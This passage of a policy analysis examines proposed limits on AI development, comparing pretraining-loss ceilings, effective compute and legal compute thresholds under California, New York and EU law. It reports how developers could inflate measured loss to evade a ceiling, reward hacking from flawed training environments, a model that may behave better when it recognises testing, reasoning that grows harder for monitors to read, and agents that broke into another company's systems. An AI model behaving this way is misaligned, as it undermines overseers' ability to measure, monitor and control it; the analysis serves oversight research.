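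The relationship between loss and ability seems to change over time. According to 机器之心, METR found no acceleration in the index scores of OpenAI's models comparable to the acceleration in their loss. The same limit on loss may therefore correspond to a different level of ability next year.

### Making the loss look worse

Kaplan's second objection is that a developer under a ceiling has an incentive to make its loss look high. Kaplan lists several ways to do this without weakening the finished model. The developer could change how the learning rate falls at the end of pretraining, train the model partly on some other objective, or leave the test text in a format that differs from the training data. Customers don't choose models by pretraining loss, so a worse figure does the company almost no harm. To lower its score on a capability index, the developer would have to make a worse product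 or file a false report, and an auditor is more likely to catch a false report than one of these adjustments.

Such changes work because of how loss is calculated. Larsen and colleagues give the extreme case of a model that never outputs the letter Z. It gives zero probability to any token containing a Z. Because the negative logarithm of zero is infinite, its loss is infinite however capable it is. An auditor would notice that, but milder versions are possible. Suppose that 1% of the tokens in the test code follow a formatting convention missing from the training data, and the model gives each of them a probability of 1 in 10,000 instead of 1 in 2. The average loss rises by 0.085. OpenAI's internal model would go from 0.732 to 0.817, well above the level at which OpenAI's models began to produce major mathematical results. At the recent pace, this change would hide more than six months of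 progress.

Loss can also be high without any attempt to cheat, because it depends on a model's confidence as well as its accuracy. *Perplexity Cannot Always Tell Right from Wrong* (2026) proves that choosing the model with the lower perplexity does not always select the more accurate one. For example, one model might give the right token a probability of 0.9 at nine places out of ten and 0.001 at the tenth, for a loss of 0.79. Another might give the right token 0.8 at eight places and 0.2 at the other two, where it gives a wrong token a higher probability. The second model is right less often, but its loss is 0.50.

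How serious this is depends on who checks. In a comment on Davidmanheim's post, Zach Stein-Perlman said perplexity is easy to distort with little effect on the abilities that matter. Davidmanheim answered that most other plausible measures would be even easier to distort, though he agreed that deliberate sabotage on a known dataset would be simple. Larsen and colleagues would have technical auditors read the training code and data, and perhaps train the model briefly to bring out abilities that the company had hidden. They expect auditors to catch blatant cases, but are less sure about a company that starts training models to predict several tokens at once or changes its tokenizer, since either could be an honest improvement. Anthropic's fourfold trigger had the same weakness, but a company would be more tempted to distort its figure under a ceiling, because it would gain permission to continue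 rather than just postpone one round of tests.

### The move into reinforcement learning

Kaplan expects developers under a limit on pretraining loss to take smaller, cheaper pretrained models and apply far more reinforcement learning, or even to move ordinary next-token prediction into the reinforcement learning stage, where the limit would not count it. He thinks this route could be more dangerous. Anthropic runs thousands of reinforcement learning environments (sets of tasks with automatic scoring), and a scoring mistake in just one can teach a model to earn points in ways nobody intended. 凤凰网科技's *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026) adds that Anthropic has evidence linking flawed environments to some recent incidents.

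Kaplan also published misalignment scores from an automated audit of four Claude models that had gone through post-training together. Lower scores are better:

| Model, from weakest to strongest pretraining | Misalignment score |
|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 3.19 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 3.10 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 2.79 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 2.67 |

He thinks a model with better pretraining generalises better from its alignment training. He calls the evidence preliminary, partly because Fable 5.2 was also the model most likely to recognise that it was being tested and may have behaved better for that reason. The argument also has a gap, because the four models differ in their pretraining, whereas under a ceiling, pretraining would stay constant while reinforcement learning increased. To show that this is dangerous, Anthropic would need to compare versions of one pretrained model given different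 amounts of reinforcement learning.

OpenAI has the opposite worry, and the evidence for it is also substantial. It found that as pretraining loss falls, models can do more tasks without writing out their reasoning, so reading that reasoning reveals less of what they are doing. OpenAI also reported that the written reasoning of GPT-6 Astra had become somewhat harder to read, and Anthropic found that Claude Mythos 5.1 was better than earlier models at controlling its written reasoning on request. Kaplan accepts these findings but answers that pretraining also improves the models used as monitors, so on balance he would worry more about unlimited reinforcement learning on a capped base. Neither company has published a direct test of which effect is larger.

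### A common test text

If the two companies' loss figures were directly comparable, a shared limit would be absurd. Claude 1 had a loss of 0.313 in 2023, less than half the level at which Pachocki expects the next transformative abilities in OpenAI's models.

Part of the difference comes from the tokenizers. Suppose one company's tokenizer cuts a file of 1,000 characters into 250 tokens, and its model has an average loss of 0.80 per token, or 200 in total. Another company's tokenizer cuts the same file into 400 tokens, and its model averages 0.50 per token, also 200 in total. The models predict the file equally well, but only the second is below a ceiling of 0.70 per token. Davidmanheim points out that Anthropic uses many more tokens per word than OpenAI, which lowers its loss per token. Dividing the total loss by the number of characters corrects for this and gives 0.20 for both models.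 OpenAI staff replied that such an adjustment is not hard. It may also matter within one company, since OpenAI changed its tokenizer between GPT-4 and GPT-4o, and Mowshowitz mentions a concern that the published curve does not correct for the change.

Tokenizer differences cannot easily explain the whole gap. If GPT-6.2 Astra and Fable 5.2 predicted the same code equally well, Anthropic's tokenizer would have to produce about 3.2 times as many tokens to lower the loss per token from 0.761 to 0.237. The test texts also differ, and some code is much more predictable than other code. oaoage reports Kaplan's view that only the slopes of the two curves are comparable. Percentage changes remove any constant tokenizer effect. From the best public model to the best internal one, loss fell by 3.8% at OpenAI and 5.1% at Anthropic. But each text has its own unpredictable part, which no model can learn,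 so these percentages do not show which company gained more.

A usable common test would therefore need text that no developer has trained on, presented in a fixed format and scored per character. Ivanov's study shows that much of this is feasible. He adjusted for tokenizers and used only text that appeared after the models' training data ended. He also addressed a criticism by the philosopher Toby Ord, that recent models may do well on OpenAI's test because companies now train them on more code. Ivanov got nearly the same overall result with web text, code or a mixture of other material, although the results for individual datasets agreed less well.

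Such a test would be harder to maintain than to build. Private code works well because it never leaves the company, but a shared text loses that protection once developers can see it. Someone would have to write or collect new text regularly and retest older models on it, to distinguish changes in the text's difficulty from changes in the models. The sample would also have to be large, and OpenAI concedes that its own held-out set is small. Whoever runs the test would need access to each company's raw pretrained model. Larsen and colleagues think a reasonable third party could prepare a shared dataset fairly easily, which seems right, but that third party would still need access to the models.

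### Loss alongside other measures

Kaplan would keep pretraining loss as an early warning. He considers it a better guide to ability than total training compute, now that most of the Claude models released in 2026 have taken under 10^26 operations. He would also track three things after training: general ability on an index, the ability to evade monitoring, and how much AI is speeding up AI research and with how much human involvement. Independent evaluators working inside the companies would test the internal models, an arrangement to which both OpenAI and Anthropic have committed. He would add a waiting period before a company uses a new frontier model to develop stronger ones.

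This package covers the gap that the Sonnet and o3 figures expose, but it is less definite than a ceiling. Before Kaplan's reply, Mowshowitz had complained that Anthropic preferred capability tests but had not named a concrete alternative. Kaplan has now named one, but an index and a list of things to track are not a limit until someone attaches numbers and consequences to them. Pachocki's proposal has the form of a limit, but The Rupture Brief's *OpenAI's Chief Scientist Wants Rival Labs to Agree on a Stopping Point* (2026) notes that it names no outside verifier.

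Independent readers mostly welcomed the data but disagreed about the limit. Cotra, in a comment that Mowshowitz quotes, called perplexity a natural metric to track and build limits around. Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, would give at least as much attention to the share of work on new models that AI does and to whether monitoring is improving. Stein-Perlman rejects restricting which models a company may train. He argues that researchers would keep finding better methods while the limit held, and that a rival that stole those methods could end the slowdown at once. He would rather cap the compute that companies use or make them wait before deploying new models.

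Larsen and colleagues share the concern about unused methods, and think existing pretrained models may already be good enough to become superhuman AI researchers through post-training alone. They still prefer a limit based on pretraining loss to no limit, provided that a third party judges compliance. They think companies that had accepted one workable standard could fix its faults as they appeared and add limits on post-training later. They would support the pretraining limit much more strongly if it also restricted research into better pretraining methods.

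## Whether a law could use effective compute

The limits that Pachocki and Kaplan discuss would bind only companies that accepted them, whereas a law binds every company within its scope. The main AI laws in the United States and the European Union use raw operation counts, with no adjustment for better methods. To use effective compute instead, lawmakers would have to turn a measure that companies applied to their own models into one enforceable against those companies.

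### How existing laws count compute

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, known as SB 53, took effect in January 2026. It defines a frontier model as a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^26 operations, including those used in the original training run and in any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other material change by the developer. The law covers any company that has trained such a model or has started a training run intended to pass that threshold. A covered company with annual revenue above $500 million must also publish and follow a safety framework, and faces a penalty of up to $1 million for each violation.

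Only the legislature can change the 10^26 figure. An early California State Assembly analysis describes a version of the bill that would have let the Attorney General update the definition of a covered developer by regulation. A later Assembly analysis lists the removal of that power among several concessions to opponents. An earlier bill, the *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier AI Act (SB 1047)*, would have let a state agency set the thresholds, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in 2024.

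From 2027, California's Department of Technology will advise on redefining the scope of SB 53, according to a California Legislature analysis. The department must consider whether a company can know before training that the law will apply to it, how simple that is to determine, and whether outsiders can verify the answer. Effective compute does poorly on all three criteria, for the reasons given in the first section.

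New York's RAISE Act also sets its threshold at 10^26 operations. The version the legislature passed in June 2025 covered models whose training compute cost more than $100 million. It also covered models distilled from a frontier model at a compute cost above $5 million, which a threshold based only on operations would not cover. Amendments agreed with the governor brought the law closer to California's, including by adopting its $500 million revenue test. AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), a think tank's comparison of state laws, identifies a third act of this kind in Illinois.

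The EU AI Act has a lower and more flexible threshold. It presumes that a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^25 operations carries systemic risk, and the provider must notify the European Commission within two weeks. The provider can argue that the model is not that capable. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold, using criteria such as benchmark results and number of users. It can amend the threshold through delegated acts, a form of secondary legislation, and the Act names algorithmic improvements as a reason to do so.

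| | California (SB 53) | New York (RAISE Act) | European Union (AI Act) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Threshold | Over 10^26 operations | Over 10^26 operations | Over 10^25 operations |
| What counts | Training, fine-tuning, reinforcement learning and other material changes | Training; the 2025 bill also covered distilled models | All work meant to improve the model before release, including making synthetic data |
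| Effect | Safety duties, heavier for companies with revenue over $500 million | Similar to California's | Presumption of systemic risk, which the provider can contest |
| Who can change the figure | Legislature | Legislature | European Commission |

Under the Commission's guidelines of July 2025, a provider can estimate training compute from its chips and running time or from the size of the model and its training text, and the estimate should be accurate to within 30%. That margin would be demanding but not absurd for effective compute. With an exponent of 0.05, a 30% difference in compute corresponds to a difference of about 1.3% in reducible loss. In the earlier worked example, plausible changes to the exponent moved the result by 20% one way and 40% the other.

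The guidelines also use a ratio of raw compute. A company that modifies someone else's model takes on a provider's duties if the modification uses more than a third of the original model's training compute. The company often won't know the original figure, so the Commission supplied a substitute of one third of the relevant legal threshold. EU rules can therefore use a ratio, but even one based on plain operation counts needed a fallback for companies that don't know the baseline.

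### Effective compute in the EU code of practice

Effective compute came closest to official use in the EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, a voluntary code that providers can use to show compliance with the AI Act. The third draft, from March 2025, called for risk assessment at milestones set before training. One suggested milestone was every two- to fourfold increase in effective compute, a range that matched OpenAI's and Anthropic's intervals at the time. Others were stages of development, such as the end of fine-tuning, and predetermined levels of training loss.

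The final code, published in July 2025, dropped the multiple. Signatories run lighter tests at "appropriate trigger points", which they may define by time, training compute, stage of development, user access or the compute used to run the model, among other things. They must describe and justify these points in their safety frameworks. A developer could still choose a fourfold rise in effective compute, but the code does not require it. By the time the code was published, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had both removed their own multiples, so the drafters had less company practice to draw on than when they started.

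### Frontier models below the threshold

In December 2026 Kaplan disclosed that most of the Claude models Anthropic had released that year, including some that advanced the frontier, took fewer than 10^26 operations to train. He added that public estimates had typically been too high. *backslashN's Shortform* (2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, reports that Sam McCandlish of Anthropic clarified that the count includes post-training and reinforcement learning. Vladimir Nesov, a commenter there, cautions that since Kaplan said only "most", the largest models, Mythos and Fable, could still be above 10^26, and probably Opus 5.5 too. He guesses that the models below it include Opus 4.5 to 4.8.

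Under SB 53, a model below the line is not a frontier model, however capable it is. Anthropic would remain a frontier developer, and would still need a framework, as long as it had trained at least one model above the line. But the act would not require it to publish a transparency report when it released a model below the line. Anthropic publishes system cards for its models anyway. The act would not cover a company that built only efficient models below the line, even if it had billions in revenue. The bill's supporters had not expected this. An argument for the bill in a California Legislature analysis describes the companies above 10^26 as those spending hundreds of millions of dollars to train the most advanced models.

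How far a model falls below the threshold depends on how the law counts operations. Suppose a company pretrains a base model with 7 × 10^25 operations and applies 2 × 10^25 of reinforcement learning, for a total of 9 × 10^25. Six months later it applies another 2 × 10^25 to the same weights and releases the result under a new name. SB 53 counts later modifications to a preceding model, so the new release totals 1.1 × 10^26 and is a frontier model, although no single run reached the threshold. If the company instead returned to the base model and applied 2.5 × 10^25 of reinforcement learning, the total would be 9.5 × 10^25 and the release would not be a frontier model. The two routes could produce equally capable models.

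Synthetic data creates more uncertainty. The Californian rule lists what the count "shall include" but does not mention operations used to generate training text, which the EU counts. If the company in this example had used 3 × 10^25 operations to generate such text, its first model would count as 1.2 × 10^26 operations under the EU method and 9 × 10^25 under a narrow reading of the Californian rule. McCandlish's clarification covers post-training but does not settle whether synthetic data counts.

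The disclosure is a strong argument for counting methods as well as operations. It is much weaker as an argument for any particular conversion. The 10^26 figure entered American policy with a presidential executive order in October 2023. Three years of efficiency gains at the rates in the earlier table give very different modern equivalents:

| Efficiency gain per year | Operations in late 2026 that match 10^26 in late 2023 |
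|---|---|
| 1.57x | 2.6 × 10^25 |
| 3x | 3.7 × 10^24 |
| 6x | 4.6 × 10^23 |
| 10x | 1.0 × 10^23 |

The figures in the top and bottom rows differ by a factor of about 260. A legislature that wanted to keep the threshold at its original level of ability would have little idea where to set it, and the lower figures would bring in many companies that nobody considers frontier developers.

A simpler correction is California's AB 1, which Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan introduced on 7 December 2026. The bill would cut SB 53's threshold tenfold, to 10^25 operations, and add real enforcement, as Mowshowitz (2026) explains in *RTFB*. The cut would offset about two years of better methods if efficiency triples each year, or one year if it grows tenfold. It applies the same efficiency factor to every developer, however efficient each one is, but developers can calculate whether their models cross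 the threshold.

Compute is only one limit on what SB 53 covers. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into another company's systems during a test. Pho (2026) reports in *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* that SB 53 did not cover the incident. Scott Wiener, the senator who wrote the law, considers that a mistake.

### From company policy to statute

Heim and Koessler judged in 2024 that effective compute suited companies' internal use but not yet regulation. The case for raw compute has weakened since then, because efficient models now reach the frontier while staying below a legal compute threshold. backslashN also concludes that international agreements that rely on monitoring large computing clusters are at risk of failing, since dangerous training runs may soon fit into clusters that nobody monitors. But the objections to effective compute were mostly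 about how to measure it, and companies have published no agreed method since.

Anthropic chose the baseline for its own effective-compute trigger, could replace the metric, and risked only an extra round of tests if it was too cautious. Each of these conditions would change if the trigger became law.

A statute needs a definition that stays the same until someone lawfully changes it. Suppose a law froze a 2026 reference method. With raw compute growing fourfold a year and efficiency threefold, the leading models would be about 1,700 times beyond the reference after three years, and small differences in the fitted curve would then produce large differences in the estimate. The regulator could adopt a new reference each year and chain the results together, as statisticians do with price indexes, but errors would compound. If every yearly link overstated progress by 20%, the total after six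 years would be about three times the true figure.

The definition also has to treat companies equally. If each company used its own curve, two companies could make the same improvement and only one might have to run a round of tests for the state. A public reference curve would solve this. A government laboratory could train a series of small models with a published method, using up to perhaps 10^24 operations for the largest. Given the chip speed in the first section, that run would take a thousand A100s about five weeks at full speed, or two to three times as long in practice, which a state could afford. Frontier models would still use a hundred or more times as much compute as the largest reference model, and the regulator would have to run every company's pretrained model on a common test text.

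Differences between companies' baselines matter less for deciding when a company must retest than for deciding whether the law covers it. Suppose two companies release equally capable models, each worth 8 units of the reference method's compute. The first company last tested a model worth 4 units, and the second last tested one worth 1.5. Their increases are twofold and 5.3-fold, so a rule that requires new tests after a fourfold increase would apply only to the second company. That is reasonable, because its last tests are further out of date. Using the same ratio to decide which company the law covers would be hard to defend, because their new models are equally capable.

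Measurement error does the most harm when a party has to prove its case. Suppose careful estimates of an increase have a standard error of a factor of 1.25, roughly the effect of the changes of exponent in the earlier example. If the regulator had to show with 95% confidence that a model's effective compute had risen fourfold, it could act only when its best estimate reached about 5.8. If the developer had to show with the same confidence that it had not, the developer would need to test once its best estimate reached about 2.8. Under the ordinary civil standard of more likely than not, the threshold would return to 4.0, but two honest experts with slightly different fits could then disagree about whether there was an offence. The burden of proof would therefore matter more than the choice between a threefold and a fivefold rule.

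A company would also have more to gain from a favourable estimate. A developer with $500 million in yearly revenue, the threshold for SB 53's heavier duties, earns about $42 million a month. If a month of compulsory tests delayed a release and cost the developer even 3% of that, about $1.25 million, it would lose less by skipping the tests and paying California's maximum fine. EU fines for these models can reach 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Fines that large make skipping the tests less attractive, but they also give companies more reason to challenge disputed measurements in court.

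Westover and Sheffield (2026), in *How should we define "capabilities activities" for the purpose of pacing?*, consider which uses of a company's computers a law limiting AI research should count as making AI more capable. They want a definition that companies can't evade by relabelling their work and that reasonable experts would mostly apply in the same way. Where a perfect boundary is impossible, they prefer to count too much rather than too little. That preference also suits effective compute, because an unnecessary test does far less harm than a missed one. But effective compute does not meet the requirement that experts mostly agree, at least while published exponents range from about 0.05 to 0.15.

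Raw operations remain easier to audit than effective compute. In *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, Dean and Larsen (2026) propose that companies log the purpose and hours of every job on their chips, so that auditors could check how much compute goes to improving AI. They concede that a company determined to cheat could defeat the simplest version, but argue that extra checks could hold the error to about 6%. With that error, a fourfold increase could be measured as anywhere from 3.8-fold to 4.2-fold. Their proposal tracks how a whole company divides its compute, which is harder than totaling the operations in one training run.

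### What an outside evaluator could see

In 2026 METR got closer to a developer's internal data than an ordinary regulator does. METR staff equivalent to about two and a half full-time people worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October, according to Bot Mutiny. METR took no payment, though Anthropic supplied free use of its models. The internal data they studied covered how capable each model was, including unreleased ones, and how much compute it took, which is most of what an efficiency estimate requires.

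The access was enough for METR to answer one question that bears on effective compute, which is whether faster growth in training compute explained Anthropic's acceleration. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, reports that METR was confident it did not. An outsider with only public information could not have established this, especially because public estimates of the company's compute were too high.

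METR did not have unrestricted access to Anthropic's internal systems or unreleased models, however. An inspector with such limited access can check a company's calculations but may not be able to check the measurements behind them. To verify a fourfold increase independently, the inspector would have to run the pretrained models on the test text, or watch the company do it. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI allowed something close to this for METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, when they gave METR access to their most capable internal models, including the models' unedited written reasoning.

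The public learned much less, because Anthropic could redact anything that was not already public, and it redacted most of the key evidence. METR could freely share its broadest conclusions about risk, and it could disclose that redactions had taken place and whether its findings depended on them. It also published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. Some redactions were hard to describe without revealing what they hid. In the spring exercise, by contrast, METR reported that the companies had redacted nothing important to its conclusions, apart from exceptions it marked in the text.

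Anthropic's concern about helping other developers would also apply to effective compute, because a competitor who saw a file proving a large efficiency gain would learn what was achievable and perhaps how to achieve it. But companies can quickly change their view of what is too sensitive to publish. Four weeks after METR's assessment appeared, Anthropic published its pretraining losses going back to Claude 1.

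A law could require companies to show the evidence to a regulator while keeping it from the public. SB 53 already exempts some reports, including those on the risks of internal use, from California's public records law. The public would then have to trust the regulator's reading, but a second reader can catch errors that the first one missed. When METR reviewed Anthropic's February 2026 risk report, it found that the company had counted one missing survey response as a negative one. An outsider who sees only a published conclusion could not catch an error like that, and an error of similar size in a loss figure could decide whether a test was due.

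Time is also a constraint. Eleven weeks is more than a third of the seven months a developer would take to reach a fourfold increase at the growth rate used earlier. Checking one multiplier would be a much smaller job than METR's, which covered a company's whole pace of research, but a regulator that began only after a company reported its figure would still often finish after the model was in use. Evaluators working permanently inside the company could start sooner. *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* describes Anthropic's plan for such an arrangement with several organisations, which would get access comparable to that of its own risk assessment teams. Anthropic proposes to publish measurements of the share of AI research done by AI, the oversight of AI agents, and the allocation of compute, but not of effective compute.

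### Four rules applied to one model

A hypothetical example shows how the possible designs differ. A developer trains a model with 3 × 10^25 operations, using methods five times as efficient as a baseline method, so the model's effective compute is 1.5 × 10^26. The developer's last fully tested model took 10^25 operations with the baseline method, so the new model's effective compute is 15 times as large.

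Under a raw threshold alone, the model falls below California's present line by a factor of more than three and exceeds the EU's by a factor of three, regardless of its efficiency. The developer knows before training starts which thresholds the model will cross, and an auditor can check this from computing records. If the developer later adds 10^25 operations of reinforcement learning, the total rises to 4 × 10^25 and the model's legal position stays the same in both places, even if the model improves greatly.

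**An effective-compute threshold.** If the law sets its threshold at 10^26 in effective compute, it covers the model, which exceeds the threshold by a factor of 1.5. But that result depends on the baseline curve, because the developer measures losses and uses the curve to infer the efficiency factor. If the curve's exponent is 0.06 instead of 0.05, the same losses imply an effective compute of 9.6 × 10^25, just below the threshold. With an exponent of 0.04, they imply about 3 × 10^26. A developer with good lawyers would contest the exponent, because all its duties under the law would depend on it.

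A law could use a raw count of operations, perhaps combined with revenue, to decide which companies it covers, and effective compute to decide when they must retest. Each covered company would file its baseline, test text, fitting method and retesting interval with the regulator before training. If the threshold were 10^25 operations, this developer would be covered whatever its efficiency. If it had filed a fourfold interval, and effective compute rose in step with operations, it would have to test when the run passed 8 × 10^24 operations, about a quarter of the way through. Effective compute would rise 9.6-fold in total if the fitted curve's exponent were 0.06, and about 30-fold if it were 0.04. Both exceed fourfold, so a dispute about the curve could change the number of tests but not whether the developer had to test.

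After the test at four times the old level, the model grows by a further factor of 15/4 = 3.75 before it is finished. That is too little to trigger another test, so the interval does not require a test of the version people will use. A law with retesting intervals would also need to require a test before release.

A law could instead have an outside evaluator test the finished model for dangerous abilities, regardless of its compute. The score would reflect gains from better data, reinforcement learning and tools if the evaluator elicited them. But the evaluator cannot test every model, so the law would still need a rule for choosing models, most obviously one based on raw compute or the company's revenue. Tests also become outdated quickly. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) found in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that the length of software task that models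 can complete half the time doubles about every 3.6 months. At that rate, an evaluator who took a year to design a test would face models that could handle tasks about ten times as long as when the work began.

| Design | Does it reach the model? | What could overturn the result | Later gains from reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raw threshold | No at 10^26, yes at 10^25 | An error in counting operations | Count only as operations |
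| Effective-compute threshold of 10^26 | Yes, by a factor of 1.5 | A small change to the baseline curve | Missed if loss is the measure |
| Raw coverage at 10^25, filed fourfold interval | Yes, with a test early in the run | For coverage, an error in counting; for the number of tests, the curve | Missed by the interval, caught by a test before release |
| Outside capability test | Yes, if a separate rule selects the model | Weak elicitation or an outdated test | Caught |

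The third design relies least on effective compute. A wrong estimate would change the date of a test, as it did under Anthropic's policy, without affecting whether the law applies. The regulator would only have to prove that the company had departed from the method it filed, not what the true multiplier was. The intervals between tests would still differ if each company chose its own, but the law could limit the differences by setting a maximum.

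Current law already comes close to this arrangement. SB 53 requires large developers to explain in their frameworks how they decide that a model has changed enough to need new disclosures, and to publish a justification when they materially change a framework. The state can penalise a company that breaks its own framework. A developer could therefore write a fourfold interval into its framework and be legally bound by it until it amended the framework. The EU code leaves room for the same choice in its trigger points. *Trust but Verify* (2026), a report by Scott Singer and colleagues for the Carnegie Endowment, treats the level of detail in these frameworks as one of the choices California still has to make. If the state asked developers to file their method and a numerical interval, it would have a testing trigger without choosing a measure for the whole industry.

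California may go further towards outside testing. In November 2026 Governor Newsom announced recommendations for the state, rather than the companies, to set baseline standards, and for independent testers to check models throughout training, development and deployment (*Governor Newsom's nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger*, 2026). He has also signed SB 813, which sets up a framework for independent verification organisations, and AB 1405, which creates a state register of AI auditors. These organisations and auditors could check a filed interval as well as test abilities, if the law gave them at least the access METR had.

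### When a model is "much stronger"

Proposals to slow AI research create a new use for measures like effective compute. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026), Anthropic's chief executive, outlines legislation with five elements: risk assessments, testing and auditing, evaluators inside the companies, speed limits to prevent fully self-directed AI development, and wider pacing of the frontier. He suggests one speed limit under which a company would wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before letting a much stronger model help build the next one. According to Mowshowitz, SB 27, a second Californian bill from December, would also delay the use of new models in AI research and might limit the growth of capability directly.

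The effect of such a delay depends on how a law measures "much stronger". The table uses Anthropic's figures from the previous section to show how far the two available measures diverge. It applies a fourfold limit in effective compute and a limit of seven points on Anthropic's capability index. Effective compute is calculated from pretraining loss, with an exponent of 0.05 and no floor.

| Step | Rise in effective compute | Rise in index | Over a limit of 4x? | Over a limit of 7 points? |
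|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet to Claude 3.7 Sonnet | None | 10.5 | No | Yes |
| Fable 5.1 to Fable 5.2 | 2.5x | 4.8 | No | No |
| Fable 5.2 to the internal model of November 2026 | 2.8x | 6.9 | No | No, by 0.1 |
| Fable 5.1 to the internal model of November 2026 | 7.0x | 11.7 | Yes | Yes |

The last three rows also show why the choice of baseline matters. If a law compared each model with its immediate predecessor, neither Fable 5.2 nor the internal model would have to wait, although the two steps together amount to a sevenfold increase. The law could instead compare each model with the last one that had served a waiting period, much as Anthropic's 2024 policy compared each model with the last one tested. If that was Fable 5.1, the internal model would have to wait. Even compared with Fable 5.2, the internal model is only just below the limits. A floor of 0.05 on the loss would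 raise its increase from 2.8 to 3.8 times, and its margin on the index is a tenth of a point, far less than anyone can measure.

A company would contest results like these much harder over a wait of 60 to 90 days than over one more round of tests. Amodei's voluntary version avoids this problem. As an experiment, Anthropic will wait 14 days before using each new frontier model for research on capabilities, however large the improvement. A uniform wait requires a definition of a new frontier model but no measure of how much better the model is. The drawback is that the company waits as long after a minor update as after a major advance, which is easier to accept for two weeks than for three months.
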